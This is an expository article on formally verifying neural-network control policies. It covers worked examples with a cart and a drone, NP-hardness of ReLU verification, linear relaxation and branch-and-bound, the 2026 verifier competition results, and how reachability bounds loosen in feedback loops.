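# Neural network control policies: the limits of formal verification, and optimisation layers as a way to enforce constraints

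## Policies, closed loops and the guarantees wanted of them

A control policy is a rule that turns a machine's current condition into its next command. A thermostat follows a very simple one, switching the heating on when the room is colder than the setting. Engineers now use neural networks as policies in racing drones, walking robots and power tools. A network can perform very well, but nobody can tell how it will behave by reading its parameters, so people want guarantees.

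Engineers call the machine or process under control the *plant*. Its *state* is a list of numbers that describes its present condition, such as position and speed. The *policy* maps the state to an *action*, such as a motor torque. The action changes the state, the policy receives the new state, and so on. Plant and policy together form the *closed loop*. If time runs in steps, one equation describes it:

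x(t+1) = f(x(t), π(x(t)))

Here x(t) is the state at step t, π is the policy, and f is a model of the plant, which gives the next state from the current state and the action. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, write the loop this way and then combine π and f into a single function g, so that x(t+1) = g(x(t)). Applying g repeatedly to a starting state gives every later state the model predicts. Real plants don't follow such a model exactly. Everett, Habibi and colleagues (2021), in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, add bounded noise to the plant's motion and to the sensor readings, so one state can have many successors, and a guarantee has to cover all of them.

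A cart on a straight track is about the smallest plant that shows the difficulties. It has a position p, a speed v and an action u between −1 and 1, which pushes it forwards or brakes it. With a prime for the value one step later, the model is

p' = p + v and v' = v + u.

A wall stands on the track, and the cart must keep p ≤ 10. The cart system is a simplified form of the "double integrator", a common test case. *Automated Reachability Analysis of Neural Network-Controlled Systems via Adaptive Polytopes* (2022) uses a version in which the push also changes the position within the same step (p' = p + v + 0.5u), with a small neural network as the policy.

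### A policy built from weighted sums

A neural network is a stack of layers. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant and passes the result z through a fixed "activation function". In a ReLU network that function is max(0, z), which turns negative values into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The last layer usually has no activation function. Since max(0, z) consists of two straight pieces, the whole network is piecewise linear, meaning that its graph is made of flat pieces.

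Two neurons are enough to drive the cart towards position 5. Let z = 5 − p − 2v, which is positive when the cart is short of 5 and slow. Then set

u = −1 + max(0, z + 1) − max(0, z − 1).

The output equals z when z is between −1 and 1, and is −1 below that range and 1 above it. When the cart starts at rest at p = 0, the network outputs the actions 1, 1, 0, −1, −1, −1, 1. The cart reaches position 6, then backs up and is at rest at position 5 after seven steps. The weights were chosen by hand. Training would find them automatically, by imitating an existing controller or by trial and error in simulation (reinforcement learning).

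Networks used in practice are larger, though sometimes not by much. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes a racing drone whose policy has three layers of 64 neurons. The policy runs 500 times a second on the drone's flight controller and sends commands to the motors with no conventional controller in between. In April 2025 the drone beat three human world champions in a knockout tournament in Abu Dhabi. At racing speeds the aerodynamics become hard to model, which makes conventional controllers perform worse. Training the policy in a randomised simulator is one way to deal with this.

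Networks are used for their speed of computation as well as their performance. Model predictive control, a well-established method, chooses each action by optimising a short plan under constraints, applies the first step and then plans again. Benazet, Ricca and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-based Approximate Model Predictive Control for an Impact Wrench Tool*, wanted to use it in a battery-powered wrench that needs a new torque command every millisecond. The optimiser took 115.9 milliseconds per decision on average, on a desktop processor. A network trained on 1.5 million of the optimiser's solutions took 0.24 milliseconds. Whole-body control of humanoid robots has also moved from model-based optimisation to policies trained in simulation, according to *Learning Multi-Phase Robot Loco-Manipulation via Phase-Conditioned Policy Optimization* (2026).

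*Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino et al., 2026) lists familiar reasons to distrust learned robot policies: people cannot interpret them, they generalise poorly to conditions outside their training, and small malicious changes to their inputs can disrupt them.

### What a specification can ask for

A *specification* is the exact statement that someone wants guaranteed. It must name the starting states it covers, because almost no machine behaves well from every state. Most specifications for control policies are one of three kinds or a combination of them.

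*Safety* means that the loop never enters a set of bad states. For the cart, the bad set is p > 10.

*Reaching a goal* means that the loop enters a set of good states, usually within a deadline, such as "the cart is between 4.5 and 5.5 within ten steps". Papers differ on when the trajectories must be in the set. Everett and colleagues require every trajectory to be inside it at one fixed final step. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) allows trajectories from different starting states to reach the goal at different times, so a trajectory that passes through the goal and leaves again still counts.

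*Stability* concerns a resting point, such as p = 5 with v = 0. A loop that starts close to the point must stay close to it. Control engineers usually want *asymptotic stability*, which also requires the loop to converge to the point. The set of starting states from which it converges is the *region of attraction*. Neither form of stability sets a deadline for convergence or specifies a bad set to avoid.

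A single run of the cart can meet some of these specifications and fail another. If the same two-neuron network controls the cart from rest at p = −5, the cart has more room to pick up speed. It passes position 5 at step five, brakes as hard as it can, and is at 11 by step eight, having hit the wall. The run still satisfies the goal specification above, since the cart was at 5 in time. It also converges, because the model contains no wall and in the equations the cart turns round after 11 and comes to rest at 5. Only the safety specification fails. Researchers therefore tend to verify "reach-avoid" properties, which require the system both to reach the goal and to avoid bad states.

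Requirements can be more complex, as in Manganaris and colleagues' example of an office robot that must visit two rooms repeatedly, stay out of the conference room while it is occupied, and reach the break room at least once. Engineers write such requirements in temporal logic, a formal language with operators for "always", "eventually" and "until". More expressive specifications are harder to verify, and most work on neural policies deals with the simpler kinds.

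Guarantees also differ in how long they last. A guarantee that the cart stays below 10 for twenty steps does not cover step twenty-one. A guarantee for all time is stronger and requires a different kind of proof.

### Testing, verification and enforcement

Suppose a tester starts the cart from rest at 0, −1, −2, −3 and −4. The cart avoids the wall in all five runs, getting no further than 8. But when it starts from rest at −5, it crashes. The policy is at fault, because the cart could have avoided the crash by staying where it was. The first five runs did not reveal this fault.

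More runs help, and statistics can use them to bound the true success rate. Benazet and colleagues simulated 35,000 trajectories of the wrench under the network's control. They called a trajectory successful if the network's output stayed within 2% of the optimiser's at every step, and 97.99% succeeded. For N independent runs, Hoeffding's inequality puts the true success rate within √(ln(2/δ)/(2N)) of the measured one, with confidence 1 − δ. With δ = 0.01 the margin is 0.0087, so the true rate is at least 97.1% with 99% confidence. This bound applies only to starting states drawn at random from one distribution, in a simulator. About 700 of the runs failed, and the bound does not identify which other starting states would fail.

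The simulator is another weak point. Bahnam and colleagues found that the drone's simulated lap times closely matched real ones, but its simulated crash rates were less predictive because the simulator did not model the vision system's errors accurately. Their most reliable network succeeded in 88.4% of 43 real flights, which is good enough for a race, and they attributed most of the failures to development or hardware problems.

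*Falsification* is a more aggressive form of testing that searches for a starting state from which the system breaks its specification. A single counterexample proves that the specification does not hold, but, as Manganaris and colleagues note, a search that finds none guarantees nothing. *Run-time monitoring* checks the machine's behaviour while it operates and can stop it when something looks wrong. This is useful for a robot arm but less so for a cart already moving too fast to stop.

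*Verification* is a mathematical proof that the finished system meets its specification from every allowed starting state. The specification "from rest anywhere between −4 and 5, the cart never passes 10" covers infinitely many starting states, so a proof has to treat whole sets of states at once. It also has to cover the loop, whereas much of the research on verifying networks concerns a network on its own, for example whether an image classifier keeps its answer when the pixels change slightly. Akinwande and colleagues call this open-loop verification. An open-loop result about the cart's policy, such as "u is negative whenever p is above 6 and v is at least zero", may be a useful step, but it does not by itself establish where the cart ends up.

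With *enforcement*, the designer builds the policy so that it cannot output an action that breaks a stated constraint, whatever training does to the weights. The cart's network already has this property for the limit on u, because its last stage clips z to the range from −1 to 1, whatever formula produces z. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) does the same with a saturation stage and gives two reasons: penalising violations during training diverts training from its main objective, which in that paper is stability, and verifying the limits afterwards adds a lot of computation.

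But the same network drove the cart into the wall, even though its actions never exceeded the limit. The limit on u applies to each action alone and can be checked immediately, whereas avoiding the wall depends on where the actions lead several steps later. An *optimisation layer*, a final stage that computes the action by solving a small constrained optimisation problem, can enforce much more than a fixed limit, including constraints that change with the state. Even so, this may not be enough to keep the cart off the wall.

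### Sound and complete

A *verifier* is a program that attempts such proofs. It takes a specification and either a network or a loop, and returns "holds", "fails" or "unknown" for the specification. Two properties describe how far one can rely on it.

A verifier is *sound* if it never reports a false statement as proved. It is *complete* if it settles every question in its class, given enough time. Neither property is much use alone. For example, a program that always answers "unknown" is sound. Papers define these terms slightly differently, which can mislead readers. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) calls a verifier complete if it finds a proof or a counterexample for any network in finite time, which is the sense used here. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, require only that it answer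 "true" whenever the statement is true. By that definition, a search for counterexamples that answers "true" when it finds none is complete, though not sound. Szász and colleagues also point out that soundness normally refers to the network as an ideal function on real numbers, and that the rounded arithmetic of an actual chip can behave differently.

A verifier used for safety must be sound, meaning that it never reports a false property as proved. A false "proved" may put an unsafe machine into service, whereas an "unknown" wastes time. The annual competition for network verifiers reflects this in its scoring. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that a correct answer earned 10 points, an "unknown" or a timeout earned nothing, and an incorrect answer lost 150 points, which cancels fifteen correct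 answers.

Completeness is easier to give up, because a complete method may need more time than is available. Li and colleagues describe the usual compromise. Their tool first looks for a counterexample, then tries a quick method that is sound but incomplete, and only then starts an exhaustive method, which runs until it finds an answer or reaches the time limit. If it reaches the limit, the user gets "unknown", even though the exhaustive method is complete in theory.

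How often that happens depends on the size of the network, the plant and the number of steps. For loops with nonlinear plants, Akinwande and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that scalability "remains the central obstacle". This raises the question of why it is so hard to prove properties of x(t+1) = f(x(t), π(x(t))) when π is a network, even a fairly small one. A second question is whether a policy avoids this difficulty if its last step solves an optimisation problem that includes the constraints, or whether the difficulty reappears elsewhere.

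## Why it is hard to prove facts about a single evaluation of a network

This section covers the network alone, without the plant, as it computes a single action. Each input lies between a lower and an upper limit, so the allowed inputs form a box, and the question is whether the output stays in a given set for every input in the box. For the cart, we might ask whether u always stays at or below 1 when p is between 4 and 6 and v is between −0.5 and 0.5. It does, because the network clips its output, but a verifier has to establish this from the weights.

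### On/off patterns

A ReLU neuron is *on* when its weighted sum is positive and *off* otherwise. An *activation pattern* lists which neurons are on. Once the pattern is fixed, the network is a single linear formula. The weighted sums of the cart's two neurons are z + 1 and z − 1, where z = 5 − p − 2v. The output u is −1 when both neurons are off, z when only the first is on, and 1 when both are on. The second neuron can't be on alone, because z would have to be both above 1 and at most −1.

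For a fixed pattern, the question becomes a *linear program*, the task of maximising a linear function under linear constraints. Here the function is u, and the constraints are the box and the conditions that keep each neuron on or off. Computers solve linear programs efficiently. If the maximum is at most 1 for every pattern, the property holds. So there is a method that always works, at least for a single evaluation: go through the patterns and solve one linear program for each. (For loops that run without a time limit, some questions have no such method at all.)

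Such facts are hard to prove because N ReLU neurons allow up to 2^N activation patterns. The racing drone's policy has three layers of 64 ReLU neurons, 192 in total, which allow up to 6 × 10^57 patterns.

Most combinations of active and inactive neurons may never occur. In a network with two inputs and one hidden layer, each neuron switches along a straight line in the plane of inputs, and N lines cut a plane into at most 1 + N + N(N − 1)/2 regions. With 64 neurons, at most 2,081 of the 2^64 (about 2 × 10^19) combinations can occur. More inputs and more layers raise the count quickly, so a policy that reads a handful of sensor values is easier to verify than an image classifier with thousands of inputs.

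### NP-completeness, and how to turn a clause into a neuron

There is probably no method that works for every network without going through the patterns. Katz, Barrett and colleagues argued in *Reluplex* (2017) that the problem is *NP-complete*. A yes-or-no problem is in the class NP if every "yes" has evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. It is NP-complete if, in addition, a polynomial-time method for solving it would yield one for every other problem in NP. Nobody has found such a method for any NP-complete problem, and most computer scientists think none exists.

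The yes-or-no problem here is whether the box contains an input with a bad output. The specification holds exactly when the answer is "no".

Katz and colleagues were right that the problem is NP-complete, but their proof had gaps, which Sälzer and Lange (2021) repaired in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*. To show that the problem is in NP, Katz and colleagues used the bad input itself as evidence, since anyone can run the network on it and look at the output. But a real number can have endlessly many digits, and they did not show that whenever a bad input exists, one of manageable length does too. Sälzer and Lange used the activation pattern as evidence instead. Given the right pattern, solving a single linear program confirms that a bad input exists. The difficulty lies in finding that pattern. If the number of ReLU neurons is capped, the number of patterns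 is too, and the problem can be solved in polynomial time however many inputs the network has.

Both pairs of proofs use 3-SAT, a classic NP-complete problem, to show that verification is as hard as any problem in NP. A 3-SAT formula has clauses that each join three variables or their negations with "or", and solving it means deciding whether some choice of true and false makes every clause true. Each proof translates the formula into a network, so a fast verifier could also solve 3-SAT quickly.

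Take the clause "not X₀, or X₁, or not X₂", and write 1 for true and 0 for false. The clause fails only when X₀ = 1, X₁ = 0 and X₂ = 1. One neuron can detect this:

max(0, x₀ − x₁ + x₂ − 1)

It outputs 1 for the failing combination and 0 for the other seven.

But a network also accepts inputs between 0 and 1. With all three inputs at 0.5 the neuron outputs 0, although 0.5 is neither true nor false. The translation therefore needs extra neurons that rule such inputs out, and the original proof's other gap was in these neurons. For each variable x, Katz and colleagues added max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x + ε − 1), with a small ε, and required the result to lie between 0 and ε. Every x from 0 to 1 meets this requirement, including x = 2ε, which gives exactly 0, but they believed that only values close to 0 or 1 would. Sälzer and Lange replaced ε with ½. The sum max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½) is the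 distance of x from ½, and for x from 0 to 1 it reaches ½ only at x = 0 and x = 1. Katz and colleagues later published a different repair.

The follow-up by Sälzer and Lange (2022), *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, encodes a logical formula in a network with one hidden layer and a single output. For a formula with n variables, the network adds up each input's distance from ½ and subtracts the outputs of one neuron per clause. The total is at most n/2, and it reaches n/2 only if every input is 0 or 1 and no clause fails. So the output stays below n/2 for every input between 0 and 1 exactly when no choice of true and false satisfies the formula. With m clauses, the network has 2n + m neurons.

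So making networks shallow does not remove the worst case, and neither does simplifying their weights. Sälzer and Lange prove that the problem stays NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in NP) even when every weight and constant is either zero, a fixed negative number or a fixed positive number.

### What NP-hardness leaves open

NP-hardness concerns the worst case over all networks of a given kind as their size grows. It implies that no verifier can be fast on all of them unless every problem in NP has a fast method, but a particular network may still be easy to verify. The hardness proof uses networks built from 3-SAT formulas. In a policy trained to fly a drone, most neurons may each stay on or stay off throughout the input box being checked, which would make verification easier.

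Even networks built from 3-SAT formulas can be manageable. The 2026 verification competition included a hundred of them, based on random formulas with 2 to 100 variables and up to five clauses per variable, which allows at most 700 hidden neurons. Ladner and colleagues report that four of the thirteen tools solved all one hundred, with roughly a hundred seconds for each. These formulas are small by the standards of 3-SAT solvers, so the result is weak evidence about how the tools would handle much larger ones.

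The difficulty of a proof also depends on how the network computes its function. The competition's "Relusplitter" benchmark rewrites an existing network to compute the same function with more neurons that switch within the box, which makes the same property harder to prove.

Anyone can check a verifier's "fails" answer by running the network on the counterexample. A "holds" answer generally has no comparably short evidence, so users have to trust the verifier or check a proof that may be enormous. Ladner and colleagues name a longer-term goal of requiring competing tools to produce such proofs.

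### Exact encodings

One family of methods encodes the network and the negated specification as constraints and passes them to a general solver. Any solution to the constraints contains a counterexample, and if the solver proves that no solution exists, the specification holds.

An SMT solver ("satisfiability modulo theories") accepts logical formulas about numbers, including formulas that contain "or". The obvious encoding states that each neuron is either on or off, and the solver searches through the combinations. Katz and colleagues report that in practice solvers do have to check exponentially many cases, so this encoding works only for very small networks.

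Reluplex postpones splitting neurons into their on and off cases. It gives each neuron two variables, one for its value before the ReLU and one for its value after. It then runs the simplex algorithm, a standard way of solving linear programs, and temporarily allows the two values to violate the ReLU relation. It fixes these violations one at a time and splits a neuron only when it has to, so many neurons are never split.

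Katz and colleagues tried to prove such facts about 45 prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons, takes the speeds and courses of two aircraft as inputs, and outputs advice such as "clear of conflict" or a turn. They proved, for example, that the advice is always "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away. Earlier dedicated tools had handled networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons.

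Mixed-integer programming is another exact method. It is linear programming in which some variables must be whole numbers. Let s be a neuron's weighted sum and y its output. Introduce a further variable r and a switch d that is 0 or 1, and require

s = y − r, y ≥ 0, r ≥ 0, y ≤ M(1 − d), r ≤ M·d,

where M is a number at least as large as s can get in either direction. If d = 0, then r must be 0 and y = s, so the neuron is on. If d = 1, then y must be 0 and the neuron is off. Sälzer and Lange point out that a suitable M is sure to exist only if the inputs have limits, which a box provides.

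Both encodings give exact answers, given enough time. Li and colleagues argue that the encodings scale poorly, mainly because they make little use of graphics processors, and that mixed-integer encodings suit only relatively shallow networks with ReLU-like activations. The verifier they describe, α,β-CROWN, still uses mixed-integer programming for some smaller networks but relies mostly on bounds.

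### Interval bounds and linear relaxation

A verifier can compute an upper bound on the largest possible output instead of computing that output exactly. If the bound is small enough, the property holds. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, because the property may be false or the bound may be too loose.

The simplest version, *interval bounds*, tracks the lowest and highest value that each neuron could have, layer by layer. In the cart question, z runs from −2 to 2, so the neuron that receives z + 1 outputs between 0 and 3, and the neuron that receives z − 1 outputs between 0 and 1. Since u is −1 plus the first output minus the second, the interval for u runs from −2 to 2. The true range is only −1 to 1, because both neurons depend on the same z, which the interval calculation doesn't account for. For u to reach 2, the first neuron would have to output 3, which requires z = 2, while the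 second outputs 0, which requires z ≤ 1.

*Linear relaxation* keeps track of this dependence. It encloses each ReLU between two straight lines and calculates with those lines instead, because they are easy to add, scale and substitute into each other.

Take max(0, z) for z between −1 and 1. Its graph is flat from (−1, 0) to (0, 0) and then rises to (1, 1). The lowest straight line that stays above the graph joins the endpoints (−1, 0) and (1, 1). Its slope is 1/2, and it is the line 0.5z + 0.5. For a line below the graph, try one through the origin, αz. When z is positive, αz must not exceed z, so α can be at most 1. When z is negative, αz must not exceed 0, so α must be at least 0. Any α between 0 and 1 will do. Hence

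αz ≤ max(0, z) ≤ 0.5z + 0.5.

The upper line's error is largest at z = 0, where the line gives 0.5 and the ReLU gives 0. For a general range from L < 0 to U > 0, the upper line is U(z − L)/(U − L). If the range does not contain zero in its interior, the neuron is *stable*, meaning it is always on or always off, and it needs no relaxation.

For the cart, z + 1 runs from −1 to 3, so the upper line for that neuron is 0.75(z + 2). The other neuron enters u with a minus sign, so an upper bound on u needs a lower line for it, which is α(z − 1). Together,

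u ≤ −1 + 0.75(z + 2) − α(z − 1) = 0.5 + α + (0.75 − α)z.

With α = 0 or α = 1, the largest value of this over the box is 2, no better than interval bounds. With α = 0.75 the z cancels and u ≤ 1.25. The choice of α can thus matter a good deal, and α,β-CROWN adjusts it automatically, one α for each unstable neuron, by gradient ascent. (This is the α in its name.)

In a deeper network, the procedure works backwards from the output. It replaces each ReLU with the appropriate line, substitutes the weighted sum that feeds it, and continues until only the network's inputs remain. The result is a linear function, whose minimum or maximum over a box is trivial to find. According to Li and colleagues, the procedure takes about as long as computing a gradient, the basic operation of training. It is much faster than solving a linear program that includes every neuron.

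But 1.25 is still too high, and no other choice of α does better. The verifier has to answer "unknown" or do something more.

### Branch-and-bound

The verifier can remove the relaxation error by splitting the ReLU's input interval. If it splits [−1, 1] at z = 0, max(0, z) equals 0 on the left half and z on the right half. Both are straight lines, so the relaxation is exact on each half and the error of 0.5 disappears, but the verifier now has two problems to solve.

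*Branch-and-bound* repeats this as often as necessary. It computes a bound and stops if the bound proves the property. Otherwise it chooses an unstable neuron, splits the problem into the case where the neuron is on and the case where it is off, and treats each case the same way. In the worst case it splits every unstable neuron and goes through all their on/off patterns, so the method is complete but can take exponential time. The hope is that the bounds prove most cases after only a few splits.

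For the cart, one split is enough. Cut at z = 1, where the z − 1 neuron switches. When z is above 1, both neurons are on and u is exactly 1. When z is at most 1, the z − 1 neuron outputs 0, and z + 1 now runs only from −1 to 2. The upper line for the other neuron becomes (2/3)(z + 2), so

u ≤ −1 + (2/3)(z + 2).

At z = 1 this equals 1, and it is smaller for smaller z. The property holds.

This last step used the fact that z ≤ 1. Standard bound propagation instead maximises over the original box of p and v, where z goes up to 2, and would get an upper bound of 5/3. Older tools handled such split conditions with linear programs, which are slow. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced a faster method. When z ≤ 1, the quantity 1 − z is never negative, so adding β(1 − z) to an upper bound leaves it valid for any β ≥ 0. With β = 2/3 the z cancels, and u ≤ 1 follows even when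 z ranges over the whole box. The tool searches for good values of β in the same way as for α. The paper reports speeds up to a thousand times those of branch-and-bound with linear programs. The method can also detect and discard impossible cases, such as the cart's fourth pattern.

Alternatively, a verifier can split the input box itself, which makes more neurons stable and shrinks the error of the others. Li and colleagues recommend this for control problems. They usually cut the input whose coefficient in the linear bound, multiplied by the width of its range, is largest. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of small boxes at once. The method suits policies with few inputs, because halving every side of a box gives 32 smaller boxes with 5 inputs but 2^3072 with 3,072 inputs, the size of a small colour image.

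### The 2026 competition

The annual competition gives the best picture of how far these methods get. In 2026 eleven teams entered thirteen tools. Each problem, or "instance", consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. The organisers ran all the tools on rented machines of equal cost, on 3,373 instances in 24 regular benchmarks and 245 more in an extended track. The points for right and wrong answers were the ones described earlier. The organisers then rescaled them so that the best tool on each benchmark received 100, which stops large benchmarks from dominating the total. (A small tolerance for rounding errors applied when they checked counterexamples.)

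α,β-CROWN won with 2,344 points out of a possible 2,400 in the regular track. It had also won in 2025, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Second in 2026, with 2,279 points, was Vibecheck, a new tool that a team at Stony Brook University had built in two months using the AI coding agent Claude Code. PyRAT followed with 1,814 and NeuralSAT with 1,726. Ladner and colleagues note that the best tools again combined linear bounds with branch-and-bound on graphics processors.

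α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 regular instances, or 94%: it proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples to 1,182. The judges counted one of its answers as incorrect, on a benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples. Vibecheck solved 92% and had no incorrect answers.

The largest network was VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties. This does not show that the tools can verify networks of that size in general, because the specifications in this benchmark start from changes to a single pixel, which leave most neurons stable. The tools did less well on image classifiers with fewer than 4 million parameters. α,β-CROWN solved 80% of the instances in one such benchmark, CIFAR-100, and 62% of those for two small vision transformers with under 80,000 parameters each. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 of the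 transformer instances. However, the benchmark's designers had removed most instances with counterexamples, and warn that the benchmark may therefore fail to expose unsound answers.

The control networks are much smaller and have few inputs, and the leading tools did very well on them. The table compares α,β-CROWN with SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that searches for counterexamples and computes linear bounds but never splits.

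| Benchmark | Inputs | Parameters | Instances | Solved by α,β-CROWN | Solved by SuperSimple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 13,000 | 186 | 186 | 92 |
| cersyve | 2–6 | 1,000–4,000 | 12 | 12 | 6 |
| LinearizeNN | 4 | 203,000 | 60 | 60 | 15 |
| LSNC-ReLU | 6 | 275 | 80 | 80 | none reported |

The ACAS Xu instances use the same 45 networks that Katz and colleagues studied. In 2017 some of these properties took days to check, and some runs never finished. In 2026 three tools solved all 186 instances within a limit of 116 seconds each, and α,β-CROWN took about two seconds on many of them. Splitting accounts for much of this success: SuperSimple proved 54 of the 139 true properties.

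*cersyve* concerns safety certificates, which are functions whose properties imply that a system stays safe. Each of its networks combines such a function with a policy and a model of the plant, and the specification covers an entire bounded state space rather than a small neighbourhood of one example. Three tools solved all 12 instances, including six in which the property was false. SuperSimple found counterexamples for those six but proved none of the others. *LinearizeNN* comes from a controller that steers a taxiing aircraft using camera images. A second network generates the images from four numbers, so the verification problem has few inputs even though the controller works from images. Nine tools solved every instance.

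*LSNC-ReLU* is the hardest of the four for most tools, despite having the smallest network. Its instances require proofs of Lyapunov conditions, which establish stability, for a simulated quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 80 instances. No other tool solved more than nine or proved any true property. The α,β-CROWN team proposed this benchmark, which may have given its tool an advantage, though that doesn't explain Vibecheck's result. The quadrotor's equations normally contain sines and cosines, but the designers replaced them with a small ReLU network trained to approximate them, so the proofs concern that approximation.

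The extended track also contained 50 instances about adaptive cruise control. α,β-CROWN solved all of them, and Vibecheck and PyRAT 49 each.

Of the 209 regular instances that α,β-CROWN did not solve, 207 involve networks that process or generate images. So NP-hardness is rarely the practical obstacle to proving a fact about one evaluation of a policy with a few hundred neurons and a handful of inputs. However, these results are open-loop. A proof about ACAS Xu establishes which advice the network gives in a given situation, but not whether the two aircraft stay apart for the whole encounter.

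## How bounds loosen when the network is in a feedback loop

To prove that two aircraft stay apart for a whole encounter, a verifier has to account for every state the closed loop could be in at each step, from any allowed starting state. The possible states at step t form the *reachable set* for that step. Everett and colleagues define these sets recursively. The first is the set of allowed starting states, and applying the closed loop to every state in one set gives the next. If none of the sets up to step T contains a bad state, the loop is safe for T steps.

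Li and colleagues note that computing even one such step exactly is generally intractable when the plant is nonlinear and the policy is a network. Verifiers therefore use *over-approximations*, sets that contain the whole reachable set and possibly other states. In the simplest version, the verifier puts a box around the starting states, bounds the network's actions over that box, uses those bounds to bound the next states, puts a new box around them, and repeats from there. This is sound because if one box contains every reachable state, the next one does too.

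But each box may also contain states that the loop never visits. The verifier can't separate these from the states the loop does visit, so it has to follow them and all their successors too. If a box eventually includes an unsafe state, the verifier returns "unknown", even if the real loop is safe.

### Ten steps of a very simple loop

Take the plant x' = x + 0.5u with the policy u = −x. Two ReLU neurons can express this policy:

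u = max(0, −x) − max(0, x)

The closed loop is then x' = 0.5x, so x halves at every step. If x starts between −1 and 1, it is between −0.5 and 0.5 one step later.

A verifier that treats the network and the plant separately gets much looser bounds. It bounds u between −1 and 1, then computes the range of x + 0.5u as if x and u were unrelated, which gives [−1.5, 1.5]. Reaching 1.5 would require x = 1 and u = 1 at the same time, but the policy outputs −1 when x = 1. Everett and colleagues reject this approach as too loose, since a real policy would rarely apply both of its extreme actions in every state. According to Manganaris and colleagues, early closed-loop verifiers that passed bounds on the network to a separate tool for the plant often had large errors.

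Linear relaxation keeps the action tied to the state. With the lines from the previous section and α = 0.5, the bounds on the policy are

−x − 0.5 ≤ u ≤ −x + 0.5.

Substituting the bounds on u into the plant gives 0.5x − 0.25 ≤ x' ≤ 0.5x + 0.25, so x' lies in [−0.75, 0.75]. The bounds preserve most of the cancellation between x and u, and the remaining error comes from the two ReLUs.

Splitting the starting interval at 0, where both neurons switch, removes that error as well, and the two halves together give [−0.5, 0.5].

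The three methods differ by a factor of three after one step. If the verifier restarts from a new interval each time, the gap widens quickly:

| Method | Half-width after 1 step | After 5 steps | After 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate intervals | 1.5 | 7.6 | 58 |
| Linear relaxation, α = 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.056 |
| Split at 0 (exact) | 0.5 | 0.031 | 0.001 |

Each method multiplies the half-width by a fixed factor per step, so its intervals shrink only if that factor is below 1. The relaxation's interval is 1.5 times the true width after one step and 58 times after ten, but it still shrinks, so the relaxation can prove that x never exceeds 2. Separate intervals cannot prove this, because they reach 2.25 at the second step.

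Setting α = 1 would tighten the relaxation here. The upper bound becomes x' ≤ 0.25x + 0.25, which is at most 0.5, the exact value. A verifier that tunes α would find this setting, but in a network with hundreds of neurons, generally no choice of slopes removes the error entirely.

Splitting also tightens the crude method's bounds. If the verifier cuts [−1, 1] into four equal pieces, bounds each with separate intervals and takes the union, it gets [−0.75, 0.75], which is as tight as the relaxation's bound. *Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2023) builds on this effect and chooses where to split as the computation proceeds. The drawback, as with a single network, is that the number of pieces grows quickly with the number of state variables.

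### Sets that don't fit in boxes

With two or more state variables, boxes lose information even when the bounds on each step are exact, which is called the *wrapping effect*. Suppose the plant rotates a square by 45 degrees. The smallest upright box around the turned square is 1.41 times as wide. Eight such turns bring the real square back to where it began, but a verifier that draws a new box after each turn ends up with one 16 times as wide as the original square. *Covers for Initial Value Problem* (2026) gives the general factor for a turn by an angle θ as |cos θ| + |sin θ|. Smaller steps widen the box more over a full turn, by a factor of about 480 when each step is one degree.

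The cart from the first section shows how bad it can get. Near its resting point at p = 5 the network doesn't clip its output, so u = 5 − p − 2v. Write q for p − 5, the distance from the resting point. The closed loop is then

q' = q + v and v' = −q − v.

Two steps of this bring both q and v to exactly zero from any starting values. If q and v both start between −0.1 and 0.1, then after one step both lie between −0.2 and 0.2, and v always equals −q, so the reachable set is a line segment. A box around the segment doesn't preserve the relation v = −q, so it also includes states such as q = 0.2 with v = 0.2, where the cart is moving away from its target.

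The next box is twice as wide again, and so on. Even if the verifier computes the tightest possible box at each step, and accounts for the network's clipping once the boxes are large enough for it to matter, the box for p covers 5 ± 5.35 by the seventh step. That range includes the wall at 10, though the real cart has been at rest at position 5 since the second step.

*Affine Iterations and Wrapping Effect* (2022) explains a precise rule for linear loops, which have the form x' = Ax, where A is a matrix. The long-run growth of the true states depends on a number called the spectral radius of A, and the states shrink to zero if it is below 1. The growth of the boxes depends on the spectral radius of |A|, which is A with its minus signs removed, because positive and negative terms can't cancel in box arithmetic. For the cart near its resting point, the spectral radius of A is 0 and that of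 |A| is 2.

One remedy is to describe the set by formulas that track where each variable came from. Write the starting states as q = 0.1a and v = 0.1b, where a and b each lie between −1 and 1. After one step, q = 0.1a + 0.1b and v = −0.1a − 0.1b. After two steps, the terms cancel and both variables are correctly zero. A set in this form, a centre plus multiples of shared symbols, is a *zonotope*. In *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes*, Trapiello, Combastel and Zolghadri (2023) keep such symbols across both the network and the plant for many steps, which preserves the dependencies between them.

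### Nonlinear plants and long horizons

Both examples so far have linear plants. The "unicycle", a standard test case that models a simple car, is nonlinear because one coordinate of its position changes at a rate equal to the speed times the cosine of the heading. A verifier has to bound this function as well as the network.

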